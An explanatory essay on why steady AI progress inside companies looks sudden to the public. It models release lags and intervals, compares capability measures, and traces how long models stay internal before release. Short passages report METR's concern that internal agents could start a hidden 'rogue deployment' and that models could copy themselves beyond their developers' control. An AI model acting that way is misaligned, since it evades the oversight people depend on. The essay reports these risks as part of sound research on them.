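# Why AI progress can look sudden: secrecy, release timing and public surprise

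## Actual progress, public releases and public belief

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They train, improve and test their models largely in private, and release some of them at intervals as products such as ChatGPT. People outside the companies learn how good AI has become mostly from those releases and from the demonstrations and figures the companies choose to publish. AI can therefore improve steadily inside the companies while everyone else sees a series of leaps. Investors, governments and rival developers act on what they believe, so a perceived leap can have large effects even where the underlying progress was smooth.

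This section distinguishes three curves. The internal frontier is the most capable AI system that exists inside any developer on a given date. The public frontier is the most capable system that the general public can use on that date. Belief is how capable the public and policymakers think AI is. The internal-public gap is the distance between the two frontiers, measured in capability or in months.

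### From training to release

A model's development begins with pretraining, in which the developer feeds a neural network a huge amount of text and code and repeatedly adjusts it to better predict the next fragment. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), compares this to training a compressor and says that most other techniques only harness the intelligence it produces. Pretraining produces a base model, which predicts text well but makes a poor assistant.

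Further training makes the base model useful. The developer fine-tunes it on examples of good answers, then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives that as the reason AI has advanced so quickly in coding and mathematics, while skills such as choosing a new research direction are much harder to train.

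The company's own staff then test the model, and sometimes outsiders do too. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a risk assessment described in its *Progress Report* (2026). Staff may already be using the model for real work by this time, a practice known as internal deployment. This use can be heavy. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* puts the median researcher's use of AI agents in October 2026 at $2,400 a day, at the prices that outside customers pay. Internal deployment also carries risks. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge.

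A limited release gives chosen partners access, and a public release opens the model to everyone. The time from a stated internal event, such as the end of training, to public release is the release lag. Some models never get that far, and others wait. In early November 2026 Anthropic had three unreleased models whose training had ended between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, along with an unreleased model from 2022. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the three recent ones as better than anything the public has seen. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

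### How a smooth curve produces steps

Suppose that one company leads the field and that its best internal model scores 100 on some test on 1 January. The score of its best model rises by one point every month. Every six months, the company publicly releases the model that was its best three months earlier. Suppose also that a newspaper reader hears about AI only when it reaches the front page, which happens with the two January releases but not with the one in July.

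| Date | Internal frontier | Public frontier | The reader's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 100 | 97 | 97 |
| 30 June | 106 | 97 | 97 |
| 1 July | 106 | 103 | 97 |
| 31 December | 112 | 103 | 97 |
| 1 January, a year on | 112 | 109 | 109 |

The internal frontier never jumps. The public frontier stays flat for six months (the release interval) and then rises six points overnight (the apparent jump). The reader sees no progress for a year and then a twelve-point improvement in one morning. All three columns gain twelve points over the year, but at different times. The gap between the internal and public frontiers is three points on the day of a release and grows to nine by the eve of the next.

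Belief can also shift without a model release. On 5 November 2026, after eleven weeks with the company's internal data, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised METR's staff. Within weeks, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the tone among people who worry about AI catastrophe went from very worried to frantic. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, wrote that an intelligence explosion, a runaway process of AI improving AI, now seemed to be coming in 2027 after all. No capability had jumped that week, and the acceleration METR described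 had been going on for about a year.

How much a disclosure changes people's views depends on what they already expected. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer Zvi updated only slightly, because six weeks earlier Anthropic's documentation for a model called Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Sceptics had a different reason not to change their minds, because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative and readers had to take much of the conclusion on trust. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged, in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that outsiders and policymakers struggle to judge the speed of research because most of it happens inside the companies.

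People can also miss progress that happens in public. In their October 2025 article *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl observed that abilities that would have startled people a year earlier had become minor items in product updates. They thought that getting used to such advances made it hard to keep an accurate sense of how fast AI was growing.

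### What counts as a discontinuity

A step in the public frontier is different from a break in the capability trend, which is the path over time of what the best systems can do on a stated measure. The usual definition of such a break, or discontinuity, comes from AI Impacts, a research project that studies past technologies for hints about AI. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as able as people across the board) defines a discontinuity as a single advance that pushes a measure well above what past progress would lead one to expect. Its size is the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same improvement.

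In the invented example, the old rate is twelve points a year. The second January release scores 109, which is on the line through the earlier releases (97, then 103), so the discontinuity is zero even though the public frontier rose six points overnight. If that release had scored 139, it would have been thirty points above the line, a discontinuity of two and a half years at twelve points a year.

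Real cases can be far larger. AI Impacts (2015) lists them in a catalogue last updated in 2021. One is the speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic. The steamship Oregon managed 18.6 knots in 1884, and in 1919 a First World War bomber made the first non-stop flight at 106 knots, a jump equal to 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. If ships had been getting faster at a constant rate, they would have gained about a quarter of a knot a year and matched the bomber around 2270.

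How sudden progress looks depends heavily on the measure and the trend line. Nuclear weapons represented a jump of about 7,000 years' worth of progress in energy per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in the cost of a given amount of explosive power. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time in size against an exponential trend, but eleven or thirteen years ahead against a steeper, hyperbolic curve fitted to the same records.

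AI Impacts knew of ten events that clearly advanced some interesting measure by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. It had searched for trends likely to contain jumps, so the true frequency is presumably lower. The AI cases it catalogued were much smaller. A 2007 jump in computer chess was equivalent to a little over five years of earlier progress, and the ratings of the best chess programs show no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, did not show a jump of that size either, but this is a weak test because AI Impacts had only two years of earlier competition results for comparison.

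### Continuity and warning time

Much of the argument about AI risk depends on whether such a break lies ahead. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who now sits on OpenAI's board, expects that a slightly worse system will precede any extremely capable one. If he is right, dangerous abilities should appear first in weak forms, giving people warnings and letting them make their mistakes on systems too limited to do irreparable harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, gives more weight to the possibility of a few large insights whose timing nobody can predict. AI Impacts notes that a discontinuity would make it easier for one party to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, or for a single deployment to decide the outcome.

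However, smooth progress gives warning only to people who can observe it. In the invented example, the best model outsiders can examine on December 31 is nine months behind the best one inside the company. Some dangers can also arise before a model is released. METR pointed out in its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that a model could automate AI research, or copy itself beyond its developer's control, before the public had access to it.

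Critics reasonably argue that the word "continuous" misdescribes the dispute, because continuity doesn't determine how predictable progress is. An S-shaped curve is continuous, but nobody can tell from its early part alone where it will flatten. The public frontier in the table is a regular staircase, which is discontinuous but predictable after a few steps. The two camps disagree about whether future progress will resemble past progress, so "historical" and "ahistorical" would be better labels. A feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research shows the problem with "continuous". AI Impacts grants that this would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step is only a little faster than the one before, but says it could look much like one to people.

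### Three yardsticks

Any claim that AI progress was smooth or sudden refers to a particular measure of progress. Researchers mainly use three, which sometimes give different results.

The time horizon expresses ability in hours of human work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined the 50% time horizon as the time that people typically need for tasks which a model completes half the time. METR's staff time skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve to the results:

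P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives 80%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of about 30 seconds for the model behind the first ChatGPT, about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

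That last figure had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which covers newer public models and uses longer, more open-ended tasks.

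Time horizons are a less even unit than they look. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the tenfold rise from GPT-4 to o1 lies in that easier range, so it may overstate progress. Estimates of the growth rate are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, whereas a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to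 89 with no change in any model.

The horizon doesn't capture the messiness of real work. METR (2026) acknowledged in a separate note that month that its tasks are self-contained and involve no back-and-forth with a colleague or manager. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 23% in March, which puts their 50% horizon on such work at a few hours at most. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data of this kind to argue that the famous charts overstate both the present level and the speed of growth. His claim about the level is well supported. His claim about speed is harder to judge, because the agents' success rate doubled in seven months, which is not slow.

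The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score for each AI model. A statistical model estimates the difficulty of every benchmark and the ability of every AI model together, so AI models can be compared without having taken all the same tests. The index does not stall when one benchmark becomes too easy. But it shares the general weaknesses of benchmarks, and Bengio and colleagues note that developers sometimes tune models to do well on them in ways that carry over poorly to real use. METR's study of Anthropic relied on the company's own version of the index. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautioned that an index of easily checked tasks might exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would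 make any later period look fast.

Log-perplexity measures how well a base model, before further training, predicts text it has never encountered. The developer records the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next, then averages the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A lower score is better. In natural logarithms, a model that typically gives the right token a 50% chance scores 0.69, and one that gives it 40% scores 0.92. Pachocki proposed log-perplexity as a shared measure for the industry in November 2026, when OpenAI published its figures for 13 base models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) explains that all 13 were tested on one fixed sample of the company's own code.

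Companies divide text into tokens differently and test on different samples, so their scores are rarely comparable. Microsoft could make a direct comparison only because it used OpenAI's tokens and, with permission, OpenAI's test sample. The sample is also small, and Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, though Zvi does not. A larger limitation is that the scores leave out everything that happens after pretraining. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart, and Zvi finds little difference between their base models on this measure. Over the same period, the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's models went from 4 minutes to about 6 hours.

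## How infrequent releases turn steady progress into steps

The invented company's best model gains one point a month, and infrequent releases turn that additive progress into steps. Time horizons grow by multiplication instead, and the same reasoning gives formulas for how large their steps should be. Suppose the time horizon of the internal frontier doubles every d months, a company releases a model every T months (the release interval), and each model has existed inside the company for L months when it comes out (the release lag).

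### The size of a step

In month t, the company's best internal model has capability

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(t/d)

where C₀ is the capability at the start. The model that the company releases in month t was its best L months earlier, so its capability is C₀ × 2^((t−L)/d). The next release comes T months later, with capability C₀ × 2^((t+T−L)/d). Dividing the later value by the earlier one gives the apparent jump:

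apparent jump = 2^(T/d)

Progress looks sudden when releases are far apart, not when each one is delayed by the same amount. A company that held each model back for a year but released one every month would show the public a nearly smooth curve, twelve months out of date.

The internal-public gap depends on both. Just after a release it is 2^(L/d), and it widens until the eve of the next release, when it reaches 2^((T+L)/d). With a doubling time of four months and a lag of three:

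| Months between releases | Apparent jump | Gap just after a release | Gap just before the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 6 | 2.8 times | 1.7 times | 4.8 times |
| 12 | 8 times | 1.7 times | 13.5 times |

A doubling time of four months is a round figure, a little slower than METR's estimates for the period since 2024. If the doubling time is three months, a company that releases every six months shows the public a fourfold jump each time.

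### Rivals and changes in the lag

The steps are smaller when several developers of similar strength release at different times. If three companies each release every six months, spaced two months apart, the public frontier advances as if one company released every two months, so each jump falls from 2.8 times to 1.4 times. The gap just before a release also falls, from 4.8 times to 2.4 times. The gap just after a release stays at 1.7 times, because only a shorter lag can reduce it. If all three companies released in the same week, the jumps would return to 2.8 times.

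A weaker rival does less to smooth public progress. Suppose its public models trail the leader's by m months. Its release raises the public frontier only if it comes more than m months after the leader's last one, and then only by the progress made in the months beyond m. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. With that lag, an open-weight model can take the lead only in the last two months of the interval if the leader releases every six months, and not at all if the leader releases every two.

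A company can also change its lag, and the jump then becomes 2^((T + old lag − new lag)/d). If a company with a six-month interval cuts its lag from six months to one, its next release is 6.7 times as capable as the last, although its internal progress has not sped up. The shorter lag accounts for a factor of 2.4, which applies only to that release. If the company later returns to a six-month lag, its next release is only 1.2 times as capable as the one before, and people may conclude that progress has stalled.

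Shorter intervals have a similar one-time effect. On average, the best public model is L + T/2 months old. A company that moves from yearly releases to one every two months cuts that average by five months, and the public frontier appears to advance faster while it catches up.

### Record scores on the Epoch index

If scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rise by the same number of points each year, the jump from one release to the next should equal that annual gain multiplied by the years between them. Epoch AI's data on models that beat every earlier release show GPT-4 leading for 352 days from March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 new leaders by June 2026. Their median lead was about seven weeks, and the longest, by OpenAI's o1, was a little over three months.

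In the version of the series that Epoch AI drew from its data of 1 September 2026, eight of the 17 new leading models replaced one from the same company. Twelve of the 17 came from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and two from Google. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the lead as changing hands 17 times, which makes the race sound closer than it was.

In that series, the record score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering). The table compares each step with the rise that rate would produce over the same number of days.

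| New leader | Days since the last leader | Actual step (points) | Step at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 96 | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 104 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| o3 | 16 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| o3-pro | 55 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 61 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 23 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 56 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 28 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
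| GPT-5.5 Pro | 49 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

The average step is 2.2 points, close to the predicted 2.0, but this is weak evidence for the formula because Epoch AI fitted the rate to these same models. The individual steps are a better test, and the formula predicts them poorly. The correlation between interval length and step size is only about 0.3, and it turns slightly negative without o1.

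Measurement error probably accounts for much of this. The 90% confidence interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which is wider than any step in the table. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, and it acknowledges that several leads would last longer if it counted only statistically significant increases. Claude Fable 5 takes the lead in only one of Epoch AI's two versions of the series.

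The formula does explain why some people thought GPT-5 barely improved on existing models when it came out in August 2025. Epoch AI attributes that impression to more frequent releases rather than to a slowdown. GPT-5 scored 150.0, close to the trend line's value of 150.1 for that day. It was 2.5 points above the previous leader but 24 points above GPT-4, so the same model would have looked like a much larger jump if nobody had released anything in between. Epoch AI also compared the two generations by METR's time horizon, which grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and both gains fit the longer trend.

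The sampling formula fits GPT-4's year in the lead much less well. Before reasoning models, scores typically rose six points a year, so after 352 days the next leader should have been almost six points better. Claude 3 Opus was better by 0.3. GPT-4 had started about three points above the trend line, and its rivals spent the year catching up. The formula assumes that the next developer to release a model has kept pace with the trend, but none of GPT-4's rivals released a model in 2023 that had kept pace.

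### Release intervals since 2023

Companies release models much more often than they did. Segreto's *The Release Clock* tracks seven developers and counts 8 flagship releases in 2023 (from March), 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026. The average gap between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 14 in 2025 and about eight in the first half of 2026. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* uses a broader list of 223 releases from ten developers and finds a fourfold increase in the release rate over two years. Both tallies are informal, and which models count as flagships is a matter of judgement.

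*Plotting AI model release cadence*, another informal count, finds that releases have been speeding up at Anthropic and OpenAI but not at Google, Meta or DeepSeek. From the start of 2023 to mid-2026, it lists 13 major releases from Anthropic, 11 from OpenAI and 8 from Google. On average, each of these three companies had a major release every three to five months, and together they had one about every six weeks.

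The apparent jump depends on the time between records, which has hardly changed on Epoch AI's ECI since early 2024. The index had six new leaders in 2024, seven in 2025 and four in the first eight months of 2026. Between 9 June and mid-August 2026 it gained 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but none of them beat Claude Fable 5. By 1 September, Fable 5's lead had lasted 84 days, longer than any since o1's. Keenable cites a different ranking, on which the average gap between record-setting models fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later, then rose to 28 by July 2026.

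So most of the extra releases have been models below the frontier. They give people more chances to notice progress, but they have shrunk the steps less than the raw counts suggest.

### Steps that are real

The formulas assume that capability grows smoothly inside the company, but large training runs don't produce smooth growth. A company may spend months on one run, and the resulting model can be much better than anything it had before. If such runs finish every six months and little happens in between, the company's best internal model also improves in steps, and the public sees those steps later. Work after pretraining tends to make progress more gradual, since a company can keep improving the same base model between runs. Even without that work, each step only brings capability back to the trend line, so none of them is a discontinuity.

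Some releases score above the earlier trend. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, scored 6.6 points above the previous leader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had come out 84 days earlier. At the earlier rate of six points a year, that interval explains about 1.4 points. For timing alone to explain the other five or so, Anthropic would have had to hold back Claude 3.5 Sonnet about ten months longer than OpenAI held back o1-mini. A real step in capability is more likely, though the uncertainty in o1-mini's score means the step could be about half that size.

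The growth rate changed as well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) prepared its data in four ways to keep more frequent releases from looking like faster progress. One way was to draw a straight line between successive records instead of holding the frontier flat until the next release. The conclusions were the same with all four. On the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, reasoning models brought a one-off jump followed by growth two to three times as fast. On a fourth measure, WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, one straight line fitted best. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for that test, and it cautions that the other three lean towards programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning.

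Release timing can't plausibly account for such a long acceleration. Over the 21 months from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, growth at 14 points a year instead of six added about 14 extra points, or more than two years of progress at the old rate. If the internal trend had never changed, developers would have needed unreleased models more than two years ahead of the public ones in September 2024, and would have had to use up that lead since.

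### Scores with a floor and a ceiling

Percentage scores can create steps of their own. Epoch AI's mathematics index uses a standard formula for the chance that a model answers a question correctly:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ−b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a = 1, b = 0 and ability rises by one unit with each model, from −4 to 4, the chance of a correct answer goes 2%, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95%, 98%. Ability rises evenly, but that chance rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

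Infrequent releases exaggerate the effect. If the company publishes only every third model, the public sees scores of 2%, then 27%, then 88%. The jump to 88% looks like a breakthrough, and it leaves the test almost no room to measure further progress. Many of the tests that people used to compare GPT-3 with GPT-4 have since reached this point. OpenAI's o3 scored 93% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and o4-mini scored 99% on HumanEval, a programming test, so neither test is much use for comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5.

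Guessing raises the lowest score a model is likely to get on a benchmark, and faulty questions lower the highest score it can get. For WeirdML V2, Epoch AI subtracts the score that guessing would earn, then divides by the gap between that score and the best achievable one. If guessing gives 25% and the best achievable score is 95%, a raw score of 60% becomes 50%.

### Telling an artefact from a break

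The most useful evidence would be dated scores on the same tests for every large model a developer trains, released or not. If a public jump comes from infrequent releases, the unreleased models should score along the line between the two releases. If the jump is real, their scores should stay low and then rise together. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, according to the McCandlish statement that ETV Bharat carried. Zvi writes that a single step at Anthropic's Mythos can be argued from the public models alone, but that the data point to a general acceleration once the internal models are included.

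Knowing when each public model finished training would help, because analysts could then plot models by when they existed instead of when they were released. For example, OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. Its score is 1.4 points above the ECI trend line on the release date. If the December version was equally good, it was almost six points above the line on the day of the announcement.

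## How long models stay inside the companies before release

The formulas above assume a known release lag, but outsiders seldom know it because companies rarely say when a model finished training or when staff began using it. The lag also depends on which event it is measured from. OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024, ten months after the earliest evidence of the project and nine days after an outside tester received the model.

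### Where to start the clock

The ten-month figure comes from *How useful is the information you get*, by Buck Shlegeris (who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research) and Anders. The count starts in November 2023, by which time OpenAI's Q* project, the origin of o1, already existed. But that was early research, and OpenAI presumably spent some of those ten months building the model rather than withholding it.

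The count for GPT-4 starts at the end of pretraining, about seven months before its release in March 2023. That is a clear starting point, but it has become a worse guide to how long companies hold back finished models. Developers now do much more training after pretraining than they did in 2022, so the lag can be longer today even for a company that releases each model as soon as it is ready.

First internal use seems the more relevant date, since a company benefits from a model once its staff can work with it. However, staff often start before training ends. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) cites Anthropic's account of giving staff several unfinished versions of Claude Opus 4.6 late in training, with more people using them over time. Claude Mythos Preview is a rare case where the date of first internal use is public. Anthropic opened an early version to staff on 24 February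 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. Anthropic had never held such a review before.

The easiest date to find is when outside testers gained access to a model. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects these dates from public documents. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, so individual entries could be wrong. Each date gives only the minimum time a company had the model before release, because the model may have existed for months before anyone outside saw it.

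The table adds three cases from 2026. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before the model's release. Anthropic finished training an unreleased model, which METR calls Model 2, in July, according to the Indian Express. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes an OpenAI model that made headlines for its mathematics in May and was still unreleased in July.

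| Model | Clock starts | Release | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, about August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | Project already exists, November 2023 | 12 September 2024 (preview) | About 10 months |
| o1 | METR receives the preview version, 3 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 (preview) | 9 days |
| GPT-5 | METR receives a first version, 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 4 weeks |
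| Claude Opus 4.5 | The UK's AI Security Institute starts testing, 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 11 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research, a safety evaluator, receives a version, 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 12 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Widespread internal use, 24 February 2026 | April 2026, to selected partners only | At least 5 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group, starts testing, 2 April 2026 | April 2026 | 4 weeks at most |
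| OpenAI's mathematics model | Public announcement, May 2026 | None by late July 2026 | About 2 months or more |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | METR gains access, early September 2026 at the latest | 22 September 2026 | At least 2 weeks |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | End of training, July 2026 | None by 5 November 2026 | More than 3 months |

Rows with different starting events can't be compared directly. Even a chief executive's statement may leave the lag between training and release unclear. In January 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the company had trained "Sonnet" nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic had released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, so the lag was two to five months if he meant the June version and six to nine if he meant the October one.

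An average lag would also mislead, because it can include only released models. Model 2 is still unreleased, so its final lag is unknown and grows every month. Leaving such models out makes the average too short, and the error grows if companies start holding back their best models for longer.

### What inside information is worth

Shlegeris compares the private information he would get from a job at a frontier AI company with an imaginary crystal ball that shows him what he would otherwise learn over the next few months. He estimates that the crystal ball would have to see about 2.5 months ahead to be equally useful, which is close to the median view of the company employees he has asked.

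The estimate covers any information that would help make AI development go well, so it doesn't measure the release lag. Shlegeris thinks the most valuable information is how companies train models to behave safely and how they respond when something goes wrong. He considers knowledge of model capabilities secondary. Companies now release most models soon after they finish training and testing them, so he doubts that staff learn about capabilities much faster than outsiders do. Staff also learn mainly about their own company and hear about its rivals when everyone else does.

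He talks to researchers at the companies all the time and hears industry rumours, so 2.5 months is probably too low for an ordinary reader of the news. He isn't very sure of the number even for himself.

People can also learn about a model before they can use it. Buck and Anders point out that Anthropic published test results for Mythos Preview about a month after staff began using it, though the company did not plan to release the model. Anyone who read the results learned roughly how capable the internal frontier was after a lag of about a month, but the public frontier had not moved, so the lag in what people could use was still growing.

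Shlegeris expects insiders' advantage to shrink at first, because competition pushes companies to release quickly. He thinks it could then grow sharply if one company pulls ahead, for instance because its AI speeds up the company's research. A company with a secure lead would be under less pressure to release. Each month of foresight would also be more valuable if progress were faster. At twice the speed, knowing the next 2.5 months of progress is like knowing five months of progress at the original speed.

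### What shortens the lag and what lengthens it

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 people and interviewed 25 from frontier companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. They asked what companies would do with models that can contribute meaningfully to building frontier AI. Of the 20 people who addressed the question clearly, half expected companies to keep such models internal, 20% expected public release, and the rest said it depended on the company or on what governments did.

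The paper's abstract reports that 17 of all 25 participants expected companies to increasingly reserve advanced coding or research systems for internal use. This figure is higher, but the prediction is looser, because someone could make it while still expecting some public release. The sample is small and probably leans towards people who take a runaway acceleration of AI research seriously, since the interviewers searched for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion" and asked participants to recommend other people to interview. They also used Claude to sort the answers into categories.

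The main argument for release was money, which came up in ten interviews. One startup founder thought people overestimate how likely secrecy is, because companies have to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors growing revenue. A company that holds back a strong model also risks losing customers to a rival that doesn't. Shlegeris makes the same point about OpenAI, which could hold back GPT-4 for seven months because it had a large lead after ChatGPT. He doubts that it could do so now.

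On the other side, in twelve interviews, people raised the worry that a released model would help competitors. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) describe how the incentive to withhold models could grow. A company whose AI does the work of its own researchers improves its next model faster, and that model in turn does better research. The further ahead the company gets, the more it gains by keeping the model to itself. They expected companies to cut back on external release for this reason, though they acknowledged that little was publicly known about what companies did internally.

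Scarce computing power came up in ten interviews. A company has a limited number of chips, and chips serving customers can't also run experiments. One researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. If so, selling access at ordinary prices would be a poor use of the chips.

Companies also fear copying. In distillation, a rival sends a model many questions and uses the answers to train a cheaper imitation. Fast Company Middle East reports that one actor allegedly prompted Google's Gemini more than 100,000 times to do this. A company can avoid the problem by never selling its best model. One of the academics in the interview study expected companies to distil their own large models into smaller ones and sell only those. The public would then see frequent releases with short lags before each one, while the most capable model stayed inside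 the company.

Outside testing adds less time before release than one might expect. According to miclchen, METR had an early version of GPT-4.5 for seven days, and the UK's AI Security Institute had Claude Opus 4.6 for three working days. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which would add about four weeks if a company did nothing else in the meantime. A company's own safety work can take much longer. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further refinement before it released GPT-4.

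Governments could shorten or lengthen the time models stay inside companies. In seven interviews, people raised the possibility that governments would stop companies from keeping such powerful models to themselves, and one company researcher predicted an FBI raid. But most legal duties begin when a company gives outsiders access. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) gives the example of a proposed US federal law that would ban the release of models that don't comply with its evaluation programme but has no comparable sanction for models kept inside the company. Such a law would give companies another reason not to release a model that is hard to bring into compliance.

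So far, events look most like the mixed predictions, with Anthropic and OpenAI selling models that help with AI research while keeping stronger ones for their own staff. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, at least seven weeks after it finished training Model 2.

### Did the gap shrink until 2025 and then widen?

According to one account, the time models spend inside companies before release shrank from GPT-4 until 2025 and grew in 2026. The evidence for the shrinking is suggestive but patchy. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before its release. Testers had access to GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its release in 2024, and METR had four weeks with GPT-5 in 2025. These figures don't show a steady decline, however, because access to o1-preview in 2024 lasted nine days. Shorter access for testers may also mean only that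 companies test less, not that they release models sooner.

In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Acharya and Delaney note that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it also had a model that had reached gold-medal standard in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition. OpenAI did not intend to release that model for months. Acharya and Delaney saw this arrangement as increasingly normal.

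The case for a widening gap in 2026 rests heavily on *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which the news site Axios published on 24 November. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than any they have released. Many employees no longer believe that the companies can release these models safely. Some people inside and outside the companies want to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others want to stop training new ones. Business Today's *Stop training new models* adds that one option under consideration is to give customers access through business, scientific and mathematical applications without releasing a model's full capabilities.

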